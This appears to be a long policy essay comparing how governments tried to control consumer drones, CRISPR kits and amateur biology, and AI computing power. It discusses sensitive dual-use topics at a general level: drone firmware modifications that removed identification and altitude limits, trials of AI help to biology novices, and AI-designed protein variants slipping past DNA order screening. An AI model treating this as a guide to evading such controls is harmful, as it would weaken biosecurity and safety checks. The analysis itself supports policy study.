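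Lawsuits, warnings and site blocks made piracy seem riskier or made working sites harder to find, but copying a file remained as cheap as ever. The industry benefited for about six months in Sweden and perhaps two years in France. In Britain, enforcement moved some viewers to legal services that were already available.

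## Consumer drones, 2013 to 2026

Drones should be easier for governments to restrict than music files, which cost almost nothing to copy. Each drone needs its own motors, battery and frame, and most cross a border on their way to the buyer. Since 2013 governments have tried to control who owns small drones, where people fly them and which models shops can sell. Rules aimed at a few manufacturers have generally worked better than rules aimed at millions of owners.

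### Why capable drones became cheap

A quadcopter, an aircraft with four propellers, cannot glide, and it needs a small onboard computer to keep it steady. The computer uses sensors to measure tilt and movement hundreds of times a second, and adjusts the speed of each motor. These sensors were once expensive aircraft instruments. Smartphone makers needed tiny versions to detect when a user turned the phone, and they bought so many that the price fell to a few dollars or less. Demand for phones and laptops also made batteries, cameras and satellite-positioning chips cheap.

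The software became free. From about 2009 hobbyists and university researchers published autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4, which anyone could download and change.

DJI, a company founded in Shenzhen in 2006, turned these parts into a product that worked out of the box. Its first Phantom, launched in January 2013, cost $679 and had no camera. In 2024 DJI sold the Neo, which has a camera and can follow its owner, for $199. The entry price had fallen by about 70 percent. The best models became more expensive but did far more. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), that year's flagship, the Mavic 4 Pro, cost $2,850 and had a 100-megapixel camera and a top speed of 56 miles an hour.

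Rivals elsewhere could not match DJI's prices. In *Drones*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) estimates that China has about 80 percent of the world market for drones of this type. In 2022 a DJI drone with a thermal camera cost around $5,000. An American drone with the same image resolution cost $14,800, though it was more rugged and had a more sensitive camera.

### The owner register and the no-fly map

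In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required hobbyists to register online before flying any drone heavier than 250 grams. John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast, sued. In May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled in his favor, because Congress had barred the agency in 2012 from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December.

Registration gives the police a name only if they can get hold of the drone or read its number, and it does not keep drones away from airports. In 2013 DJI began using software to keep its drones out of the areas around airports, and it later added other sensitive places. Each drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them, a technique called geofencing. By 2015, according to Fortune (2015), customers with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones themselves.

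No regulator required any of this, and in January 2025 DJI dropped most of it in the United States. The old no-fly zones became warnings on the pilot's screen, as they had in several European countries a year earlier. DJI (2025) said the change put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", whom the law already held responsible. It also ended a delay for pilots flying near airports, who could get instant FAA approval but then had to wait for someone at DJI to review a separate request. DJI added that Europe had seen no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures.

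A collision near Los Angeles that month is poor evidence against the change because it happened a few days before DJI relaxed its limits, although critics linked the two. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that a DJI drone weighing under 250 grams damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires. The FBI found the pilot, who pleaded guilty to flying unsafely.

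An earlier study gives a better idea of how pilots behaved while the geofencing was still in force. Researchers at Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, detected 271 drone flights, and only 19 had FAA approval for that place and time, according to General Aviation News (2020). About a third of the 271 flew above the legal height limit, and three exceeded 1,500 feet.

### Remote ID

The FAA chose a different technical measure, Remote ID, in a rule it released at the end of 2020. A drone broadcasts its identity, position, height and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and the position of its pilot or its take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the identity to a registered owner, and it gives the name to police on request. The agency at first wanted drones to send the data over the internet too, but dropped that plan after public objections.

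Owners can comply by buying a drone with Remote ID built in, adding a broadcast module to an older one, or flying only at approved sites. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded alliance of universities, reports how many owners had complied by April 2025.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share | Of these, built in by the maker |
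|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50 percent | 81 percent |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31 percent | 76 percent |

These figures are based on entries in a register, so they do not show how many drones had the signal switched on, although McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways from the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, describes them as the shares of drones that were actually broadcasting. They also leave out drones too light to need registration. The last column is more informative because it shows that most of the owners who complied had bought a compliant drone, and relatively few had bought a module.

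The same researchers placed Remote ID receivers near several airports and recorded more than 6,000 flights. They usually detected a drone within a mile and almost never beyond ten. Some flights broke the 400-foot height limit, and far more drones flew in controlled airspace than the FAA's instant-approval system had cleared, although some pilots may have had permission in another way. The receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting, so even these figures come from the more compliant pilots.

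Police could not do much with the signal either. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the local, state and tribal forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. Remote ID somewhat raised the chance of catching a careless pilot, but only where someone was receiving the signal.

### From Mosul to Ukraine

Armies and armed groups adopted consumer drones while aviation regulators were still working out how to register them. Islamic State used them against Iraqi forces in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US special operations, said about 70 drones flew there in a single day. DJI responded by adding large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones.

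The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main international agreement on exporting unmanned aircraft, did little to restrict consumer drones. Under the 1987 agreement, member governments are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Consumer drones are sold in shops and carry a camera for a few kilometres. Bajema (2018), in *WMD in the Digital Age*, wrote that Cold War treaties and export controls were designed for physical goods, not software and digital designs.

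Stricter American rules still applied to some military drones. Tollast reports that Ukrainian officials found these rules made it harder to buy Western drones, which increased their reliance on Chinese ones. According to *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukraine sent thousands of DJI's Mavics to the defence of Kyiv in 2022 and bought 60 percent of DJI's world output of them the next year. DJI was not supposed to be exporting to Ukraine or Russia.

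The software limits fared no better. DJI's drones broadcast an identifying signal that let a receiver called AeroScope locate the pilot. DJI had built the system for airports and police, but Russian troops could use it to find Ukrainian pilots. DJI claimed that nobody could switch the signal off, but the Ukrainians eventually got round it by modifying the drones' built-in software (firmware). Both armies also removed factory limits on altitude. In March 2022 users complained that a DJI update stopped them from going back to older versions. By one account, people modified the firmware 40 times in two years.

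This was "break once, break everywhere" again: one skilled programmer could write a modification, and every unit with the same drone could install it.

By then Ukraine was assembling most of its own small attack drones, known as FPV drones because the pilot sees through the drone's camera. Its defence ministry bought about 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Tollast treats the 2025 figure more as an indication than a firm number, because many separate buyers supply the army. In mid-2025 the three leading American makers could together produce about 48,000 small drones a year, roughly 1 percent of Ukraine's target.

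### China's control over components

Ukraine could build drones on this scale because Chinese firms sold the parts, which gave China a chokepoint. In mid-2023 Beijing restricted exports of larger, long-range drones to Ukraine and Russia. From September 2024 it also restricted parts, including flight controllers, motors, frames, radio modules and navigation cameras.

Supplies then tightened far from the war. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers were shipping less to the United States and Europe, and that some had stopped shipping there. Skydio, the leading American maker, lost its Chinese battery supplier in late 2024, after winning a contract in Taiwan. It had spent years moving its supply chain out of China, but batteries were among the parts it still bought there.

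Prices rose too. DroneXL (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2025 that the price of Chinese drone components had doubled and that small exporters found the new licences especially hard to get. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, quoted a French buyer who said that sellers of thermal cameras now asked for double the price because they were taking more risk. Prices may not have doubled for every part, but an economist would expect sellers to charge more when a rule makes a trade riskier without ending it.

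Beijing also tried to block indirect routes. Yuriy Lomikovsky, co-founder of a network of Ukrainian defence companies, said China was refusing to sell components to Poland and the Baltic states because it knew they would end up in Ukraine, according to UNN's *China restricts drone component supplies to Ukraine*.

Even so, the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, found in October 2025 that Ukraine still relied overwhelmingly on Chinese components. FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025) notes that on the day the institute published its report, China announced wide new limits on rare earths, the metals used in the magnets of drone motors.

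If an attack drone costs $400, including $300 for Chinese parts, doubling the price of those parts would raise its cost to $700. Buying 4.5 million drones would then cost an extra $1.35 billion. That is a heavy burden for a country at war, but the drones would still be far cheaper than most of the weapons they replace or supplement.

Tollast found that some non-Chinese drone components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones, and that China dominates the supply of magnets, sensors and older types of chip. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* lists five weak points for the United States: structural materials, propulsion, batteries, sensors and logistics.

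China's restrictions raised prices, delayed deliveries and made future shipments uncertain, but Ukraine's planned purchases still tripled in a year. One reason may be that Beijing did not want to stop the trade altogether. Tollast describes it as steering production toward Russia while squeezing Ukraine, so the restrictions did more to shift the advantage between the two armies than to limit drones. Washington had already used its control over the supply of advanced AI chips against China, but China controlled the drone parts and was not the country that most wanted to restrict them.

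### American restrictions on foreign drones

The United States has tried to end this dependence by keeping foreign drones off its market. It acted through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because drones contain radios, and most radio devices need the commission's approval before they can be imported or sold. In December 2025 the commission added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. The listing depends on where a drone is made, whatever the maker's nationality, so it also covers drones made in allied countries.

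| Date | FCC action | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | No approval for new foreign-made models | Models already approved, and drones people own |
| 7 January 2026 | Exempts drones cleared by the Pentagon, and those meeting the Buy American standard | Other foreign-made drones stay on the list |
| 15 June 2026 | Exempts toy drones | |
| 17 July 2026 | Proposes to end sales of approved equipment from nine named companies, not including DJI | Drones people own |
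| 21 July 2026 | Proposes to end sales of approved foreign drones with "military-grade" features, except to the federal government | Drones people own |

The FCC (2025) stated that shops could keep selling older models, so the first step hardly changed the number of foreign drones in use. But the drones available in the United States fell a little further behind in quality each year as new models came out elsewhere. *Americans Are Missing Out On Yet Another Great Budget-Friendly Drone* (Mhatre, 2026) gives an early example, the Potensic Atom 3, a cheap camera drone that its maker could not legally sell in the United States.

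The ban has substantial exemptions. Under the Buy American standard, a firm can assemble a drone in the United States with up to 35 percent of its components, by value, from abroad. The FCC (2026) first set the exemptions to expire in January 2027, then extended them by a year. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security can also clear individual products, and makers have won these approvals steadily since March. In the fact sheet announcing the extension, the FCC said that more than $4 billion had gone to American drone firms and related producers since December, as DroneXL (2026) reported. The ban may have attracted some of this money, but military orders would have attracted some of it anyway, and the figure measures investment, not finished drones.

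Police forces rely on Chinese drones because they are good and cheap. Diaz (2026), in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*, reports that the restrictions have raised costs for departments with tight budgets.

The "military-grade" proposal would go further, because it applies to models already on sale. It would cover any drone with at least one of seven kinds of capability. *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026), a gun magazine article opposing the rules, points out that the list includes thermal cameras and laser scanners, which rescuers, firefighters and building inspectors use every day. Timm also fears that the rules could stop owners from using some features of existing drones, but Rupprecht Law, a firm that advises drone companies, expects owners to be able to keep flying what they have. The rules were still a proposal on 1 December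 2026.

DJI has also been fighting its place on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. In August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case because the lower court had relied only on the unclassified evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

### Careful users and determined ones

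The rules that changed behaviour most were those that applied to firms. A manufacturer that could lose a market will build in a broadcast signal, and most of its customers then comply without doing anything. A retailer will not stock a model that it cannot legally sell. Officials can also threaten a commercial pilot's licence or a police department's budget. Registration and airspace rules work on hobbyists who would rather not break the law, although the Embry-Riddle figures suggest that many hobbyists did not know the rules or ignored them.

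This does little to protect airports if even one person does not care. In December 2018, reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never identified a culprit. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for almost four hours in September 2025 and Munich airport twice in two days that October. In 2026, Luxembourg diverted 19 incoming flights, according to McNabb's site, DroneLife.

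Some of these sightings may have been mistakes, since a light in the night sky is hard to identify. But an airport has to close its runway if a report might be true. If a rule stops 99 reckless pilots in 100, the hundredth can still cause the same delay. Remote ID doesn't help, because someone who wants to stay hidden can use a modified drone or one that never broadcast the signal.

China makes most consumer drones, and its capital has the toughest rule on their owners. Beijing decided to ban people from owning or storing private drones anywhere in the city from 15 November 2026, and DroneLife reported that owners were selling theirs before the deadline. Owners can hide a drone, but they have to take it outside to use it, where others can see it. This gives Beijing's police an advantage that record companies never had against file sharing, though the drones people sold are presumably still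 in use elsewhere.

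## CRISPR kits and amateur biology, 2012 to 2026

Gene editing is harder to spot than a drone in flight because it happens indoors, with plates and tubes that fit on a kitchen table. For about ten years, anyone has been able to buy a starter kit by post. Officials and some scientists feared that untrained people would soon be doing dangerous biology at home. Governments responded with warnings, labels and laboratory licences, but the larger obstacle for newcomers has been lack of skill. Researchers have now tested whether advice from AI removes that obstacle.

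### What CRISPR does

CRISPR began as a defence that bacteria use against viruses. In 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that scientists could use it to cut DNA at a chosen place. A short strand of RNA, the guide, leads a protein called Cas9 to the matching DNA sequence. Cas9 cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair often disables the gene, or it can copy in a new sequence that the scientist has supplied. Older editing tools needed a new protein for every target, which could cost $5,000 or more. With CRISPR only the guide changes, for a few tens of dollars.

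CRISPR made it cheap to target a chosen DNA sequence, but other parts of gene editing stayed difficult. Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the cell repairs the cut itself, so the scientist doesn't fully control the result. This makes disabling a gene much easier than rewriting one.

### What a kit contains

The best-known kit comes from The Odin, a California company founded by Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher. It cost about $160 when it became popular. The buyer gets a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, DNA for Cas9 and its guide, growth medium, plates and a few simple tools. The buyer then edits one gene so that the bacteria can grow despite an antibiotic that would normally stop them. The exercise teaches clean handling and how to tell whether an edit has worked.

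Bacteria in a tube are easy to edit because it doesn't matter if the edit fails in nearly all of them. In a person, the editing tool has to reach enough cells of the right kind, and nobody can throw away the ones it damages. Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, illustrates how much harder this is. Britain licensed it in November 2023 for two inherited blood diseases. Doctors remove some of the patient's blood stem cells, a specialised plant edits them, and the patient has chemotherapy before getting them back. The American list price is $2.2 million. The kit is also far from a means of making a pathogen, since its one edit does not make a harmless strain able to infect anyone.

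### Rules on kits and premises

At a San Francisco conference in October 2017, Zayner injected his own arm with CRISPR DNA meant to disable a gene that limits muscle growth. The following month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves, or kits for making them, was illegal. The warning did not apply to kits for editing bacteria, and The Odin kept selling them.

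California passed a law in 2019 that bars companies from selling a gene therapy kit unless its label and the seller's website state that it is not for self-administration. The notice costs the seller almost nothing and can't stop a buyer who decides to ignore it. The law probably did more to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong than to prevent self-administration.

European rules apply to the place where the work happens, so anyone who modifies micro-organisms in the European Union must first notify the authorities of the premises. Germany allows such work only in approved laboratories, and in early 2017 its regulator reminded hobbyists that doing it at home could bring a fine of up to €50,000. That spring, Bavarian inspectors found potentially disease-causing bacteria in some of The Odin's CRISPR kits, and Germany banned import of the kits. The bacteria were contaminants,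 unrelated to the gene editing.

In Britain, anyone who plans to modify an organism has to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The amateur scene peaked around 2016 or 2017 and has since shrunk, with several community laboratories closing. The regulations may not explain the decline, because the scene kept growing for two or three years after the government reissued them in 2014. Rent and dependence on volunteers may also have contributed. The United States has the lightest rules and the most developed scene, but it also has more money and more universities to draw on, and no country offers a comparison that isolates the effect of regulation.

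### The alarm of 2016

In February 2016 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, included gene editing in the weapons of mass destruction section of his annual threat assessment, citing its "broad distribution, low cost, and accelerated pace of development". Two months later, *The Democratization of Science Ushers in a New World Order* (Zember, 2016) described Johan Sosa, an IT consultant who had taken up biology as a hobby and used CRISPR to change the DNA of plants. It also reported that a panel at a National Academies summit on gene editing thought regulating such work was not feasible. The remaining options were raising awareness, setting norms and trusting hobbyists to police one another, which was roughly what the FBI was already doing.

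Gene drives caused the most worry. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a drive that always copies itself and does the insects no harm, the share roughly doubles in each early generation and reaches about 92 percent after eight generations. An ordinary harmless variant would stay near 1 percent. In 2015 biologists at the University of California, Irvine, used a drive to spread a trait that blocks the malaria parasite through laboratory mosquitoes, and some scientists suggested that an amateur could build a drive in a garage without anyone noticing.

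Zember's own example points the other way. Sosa had hoped to grow organs and quickly learned that this was unrealistic for someone self-taught.

The evidence on amateurs in general is also fairly reassuring. In 2013 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, surveyed 305 of them and found that only 8 percent worked exclusively at home. The others used shared spaces, where colleagues could see their work. Later surveys found that many amateurs have advanced degrees in science. An open database, the DIYbiosphere, lists 64 community laboratories and more than 30 other active groups worldwide. But people who are hiding something do not answer surveys or register their laboratories, so these figures describe only the majority who work openly.

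### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has long argued that people who raise such alarms mistake instructions for ability. She writes that each new tool since the 1980s has raised the fear that untrained people can now make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she explains that this fear has not come true because written protocols leave out tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Khan's customers also lacked when they bought centrifuge plans. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to teams and is lost when they break up.

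Her main case is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent full instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to their own equipment and conditions, and the product differed from the original.

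This is strong evidence that a recipe is not enough. It is less useful for judging what one hobbyist could do, because the Soviet factory had to produce a weapon in quantity and keep it stable. An amateur changing a plant needs to do neither, and even a malicious amateur might attempt something less ambitious than a state would.

*When AI outgrows our best scientists*, by SecureBio, a research group that works on pandemic risks, gives the opposing view. The group has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. If so, software could pass on much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as tacit. She replies that even perfect instructions do not teach manual skill, and that novices cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

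### Trials of novices with AI

An experiment could test both sides' claims. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public one, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

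Using harmless materials, the participants had to learn five skills that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instruction in the tasks. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

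So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, researchers would need several hundred people in each group. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. That range includes some harm as well as a large benefit.

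The AI users did get further. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and those who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Yet their opinion of the AI fell during the study, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because video can show hand technique.

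Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written and coding problems in biology.

| Study | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent succeeded | 6.6 percent |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 68.8 percent succeeded | 55.3 percent |
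| *LLM Novice Uplift* | All computer tasks | Over 17 percent correct | About 5 percent |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Virology questions | 28 percent correct | 5 percent |

The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose about three and a half times. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a similar finding. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The report adds that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used AI more did better, but AISI gives no figures for either claim. The heavier users may have done better because they were keener or more able.

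The gap between desk and bench seemed to vindicate Ben Ouagrham-Gormley until *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations. The DNA task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to use, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the AI users as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among the materials they requested. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 percent rather than 21.

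Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make those mistakes. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. They are probably right, although 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan still failed, and those who picked the right plan may have been more capable to begin with. The bad advice also fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, because the novices had no way to see that it was wrong. Better models make this part of her argument matter less, but her point about hands-on skill still stands.

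Newer trials have not settled this. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* from the AI developer Reflection described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, a Chinese rival. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help toward a biological weapon. But the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, have only begun.

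According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They may therefore be more important to watch. It will be hard to withhold AI advice from them, since some capable models are open-weight and anyone can download them.

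### Screening DNA orders

People who have advice still need DNA, and most who want a particular gene order it from a company that makes it to specification. Tucker pointed to this chokepoint in 2010. Companies that screen orders check both the customer and the sequence. Hobbyists can order ordinary genes without trouble, but a request for part of a dangerous virus should lead the company to ask questions.

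Screening of DNA orders is largely voluntary, and if one supplier refuses a customer, the customer can try another. Screening also takes money and expert staff, so firms that do it have higher costs than competitors that don't. In 2024 the US government required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised version of the requirement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

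The lists have limits too. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially bought DNA. The team were experienced poxvirus researchers in a university laboratory, although their work is often presented as an example of what amateurs could do. It exposed a weakness in the rules for sellers. More recently, researchers used AI protein-design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins on a computer, and the screening programs missed many of them. Updates have since closed much of the gap.

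Benchtop synthesisers also weaken the chokepoint by letting a laboratory make its own DNA. An authority can check the buyer when the machine is sold, but no supplier sees what the owner makes afterwards. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine, though the owner then controls the device that does the checking, as with copy protection on a home computer. For now the machines are mostly sold to institutions and make strands of up to about 120 bases, while a typical gene has a thousand or more. Joining short strands into a gene takes skill, but at least one manufacturer advertises a machine that makes whole genes.

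### How much control has eroded

Governments never controlled CRISPR because its inventors published the method, so the kits did not break a working restriction. They cut the cost of a simple edit to about $160, and most buyers used them to learn about bacteria. The obstacles to anything more dangerous were a lack of skill, materials and equipment. A decade after Clapper's warning, nobody has reported an amateur gene drive, and in the best trial, AI added little to what novices could finish at the bench in eight weeks.

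As of 2026, most of the expected erosion of controls has not yet happened. The exception is the planning stage, where AI already gives beginners a large advantage and later models have corrected errors that held people back in 2025. DNA screening is the control that could lose the most effectiveness, and its main weakness so far has been that governments have not made it compulsory.

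## Why computing power looked like a way to control AI, 2018 to 2024

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and very few companies can make those chips. By contrast, almost anyone can buy a kit to edit a bacterium's gene. In 2018 the researcher Tim Hwang was among the first to point out how much the need for these chips could matter for governing AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the argument at length. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that any resulting rules would cover.

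### How compute became the main cost

A language model is a large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model text, compare its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every word or word fragment in the data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion fragments, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

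Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and compute, a pattern called a scaling law. The relationship is a power law, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10 percent, cutting it by a third takes about four such increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Scaling laws are poor at predicting when a model will gain a particular skill, but larger models kept turning out to be more capable, and companies kept paying for them.

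Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Computing per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for less than a 100-fold increase. Developers got nearly all the rest by spending more on chips. By 2024 a frontier training run often cost tens of millions of dollars.

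Spending has kept rising since. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Training is only part of this spending. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and in 2025 about half of all its compute went to inference, or running finished models for users.

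### The four properties

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI computers are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs a very large building, permits and a big connection to the power grid. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) relies on satellite images, permit documents and company statements. Where Epoch AI cannot learn how many chips a site has, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

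Finding all the smaller sites is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A determined government could also build underground, at a higher cost. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips in a building are training a new model, running an old one or doing something unrelated to AI.

Compute is excludable, meaning that its owner can deny others access to it. A chip that is busy with one person's work also cannot do another's at the same time, while any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the encryption algorithm RSA, which the US government failed to restrict in the 1970s.

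Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent, and governments that respect civil liberties have little power over where researchers work or what they think about.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Making an advanced chip starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML has developed commercial EUV machines. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, explain why these machines are hard to copy. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not use them for commercial production until 2019.

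TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also essentially controls advanced packaging, the step in which it joins the processor and the memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

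The scarcest component of AI chips has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024, followed by a shortage of memory that is likely to last through 2027. In the second half of 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, but over the full year they used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. Restricting this memory would therefore affect little besides AI, while restricting advanced wafers would also affect phones and personal computers.

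Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 percent of AI computing capacity, and that Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Many AI developers rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government could therefore enforce a rule through the toolmaker, the chip factory, the memory makers, the chip designers or the cloud companies.

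No single country has the whole supply chain. In 2019 the United States had to press the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. But most of the other important suppliers are American or based in places friendly to Washington. The United States, which most wanted to restrict AI chips, therefore had influence over the chokepoints that it lacked with drone parts.

China has been trying to build its own chipmaking machines. If a factory prints each pattern in several passes, older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began producing in 2018. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production of DUV machines at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and reports that China's EUV prototype had not made any chips. Low and colleagues expect China to have EUV machines in large-scale commercial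 use in the late 2030s, based mainly on how long ASML, the only example, took. China has since claimed a breakthrough, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still found it far behind.

The chain ends at the data centres. In November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest that Epoch AI tracked. It could supply its computing equipment with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

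The AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reports, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth makes the largest sites harder to hide, but it also makes any fixed amount of compute easier to obtain, because there are more chips in more places and each new generation is faster.

### FLOP thresholds

Because regulators can count compute, they can also use it to decide which models need a closer look. The compute in a training run is the number of chips × their speed × utilisation × time. For example, Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, can do 312 trillion operations a second, so one running at full speed for a week does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

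Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of their top speed that they reach on average. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 A100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation:

10,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

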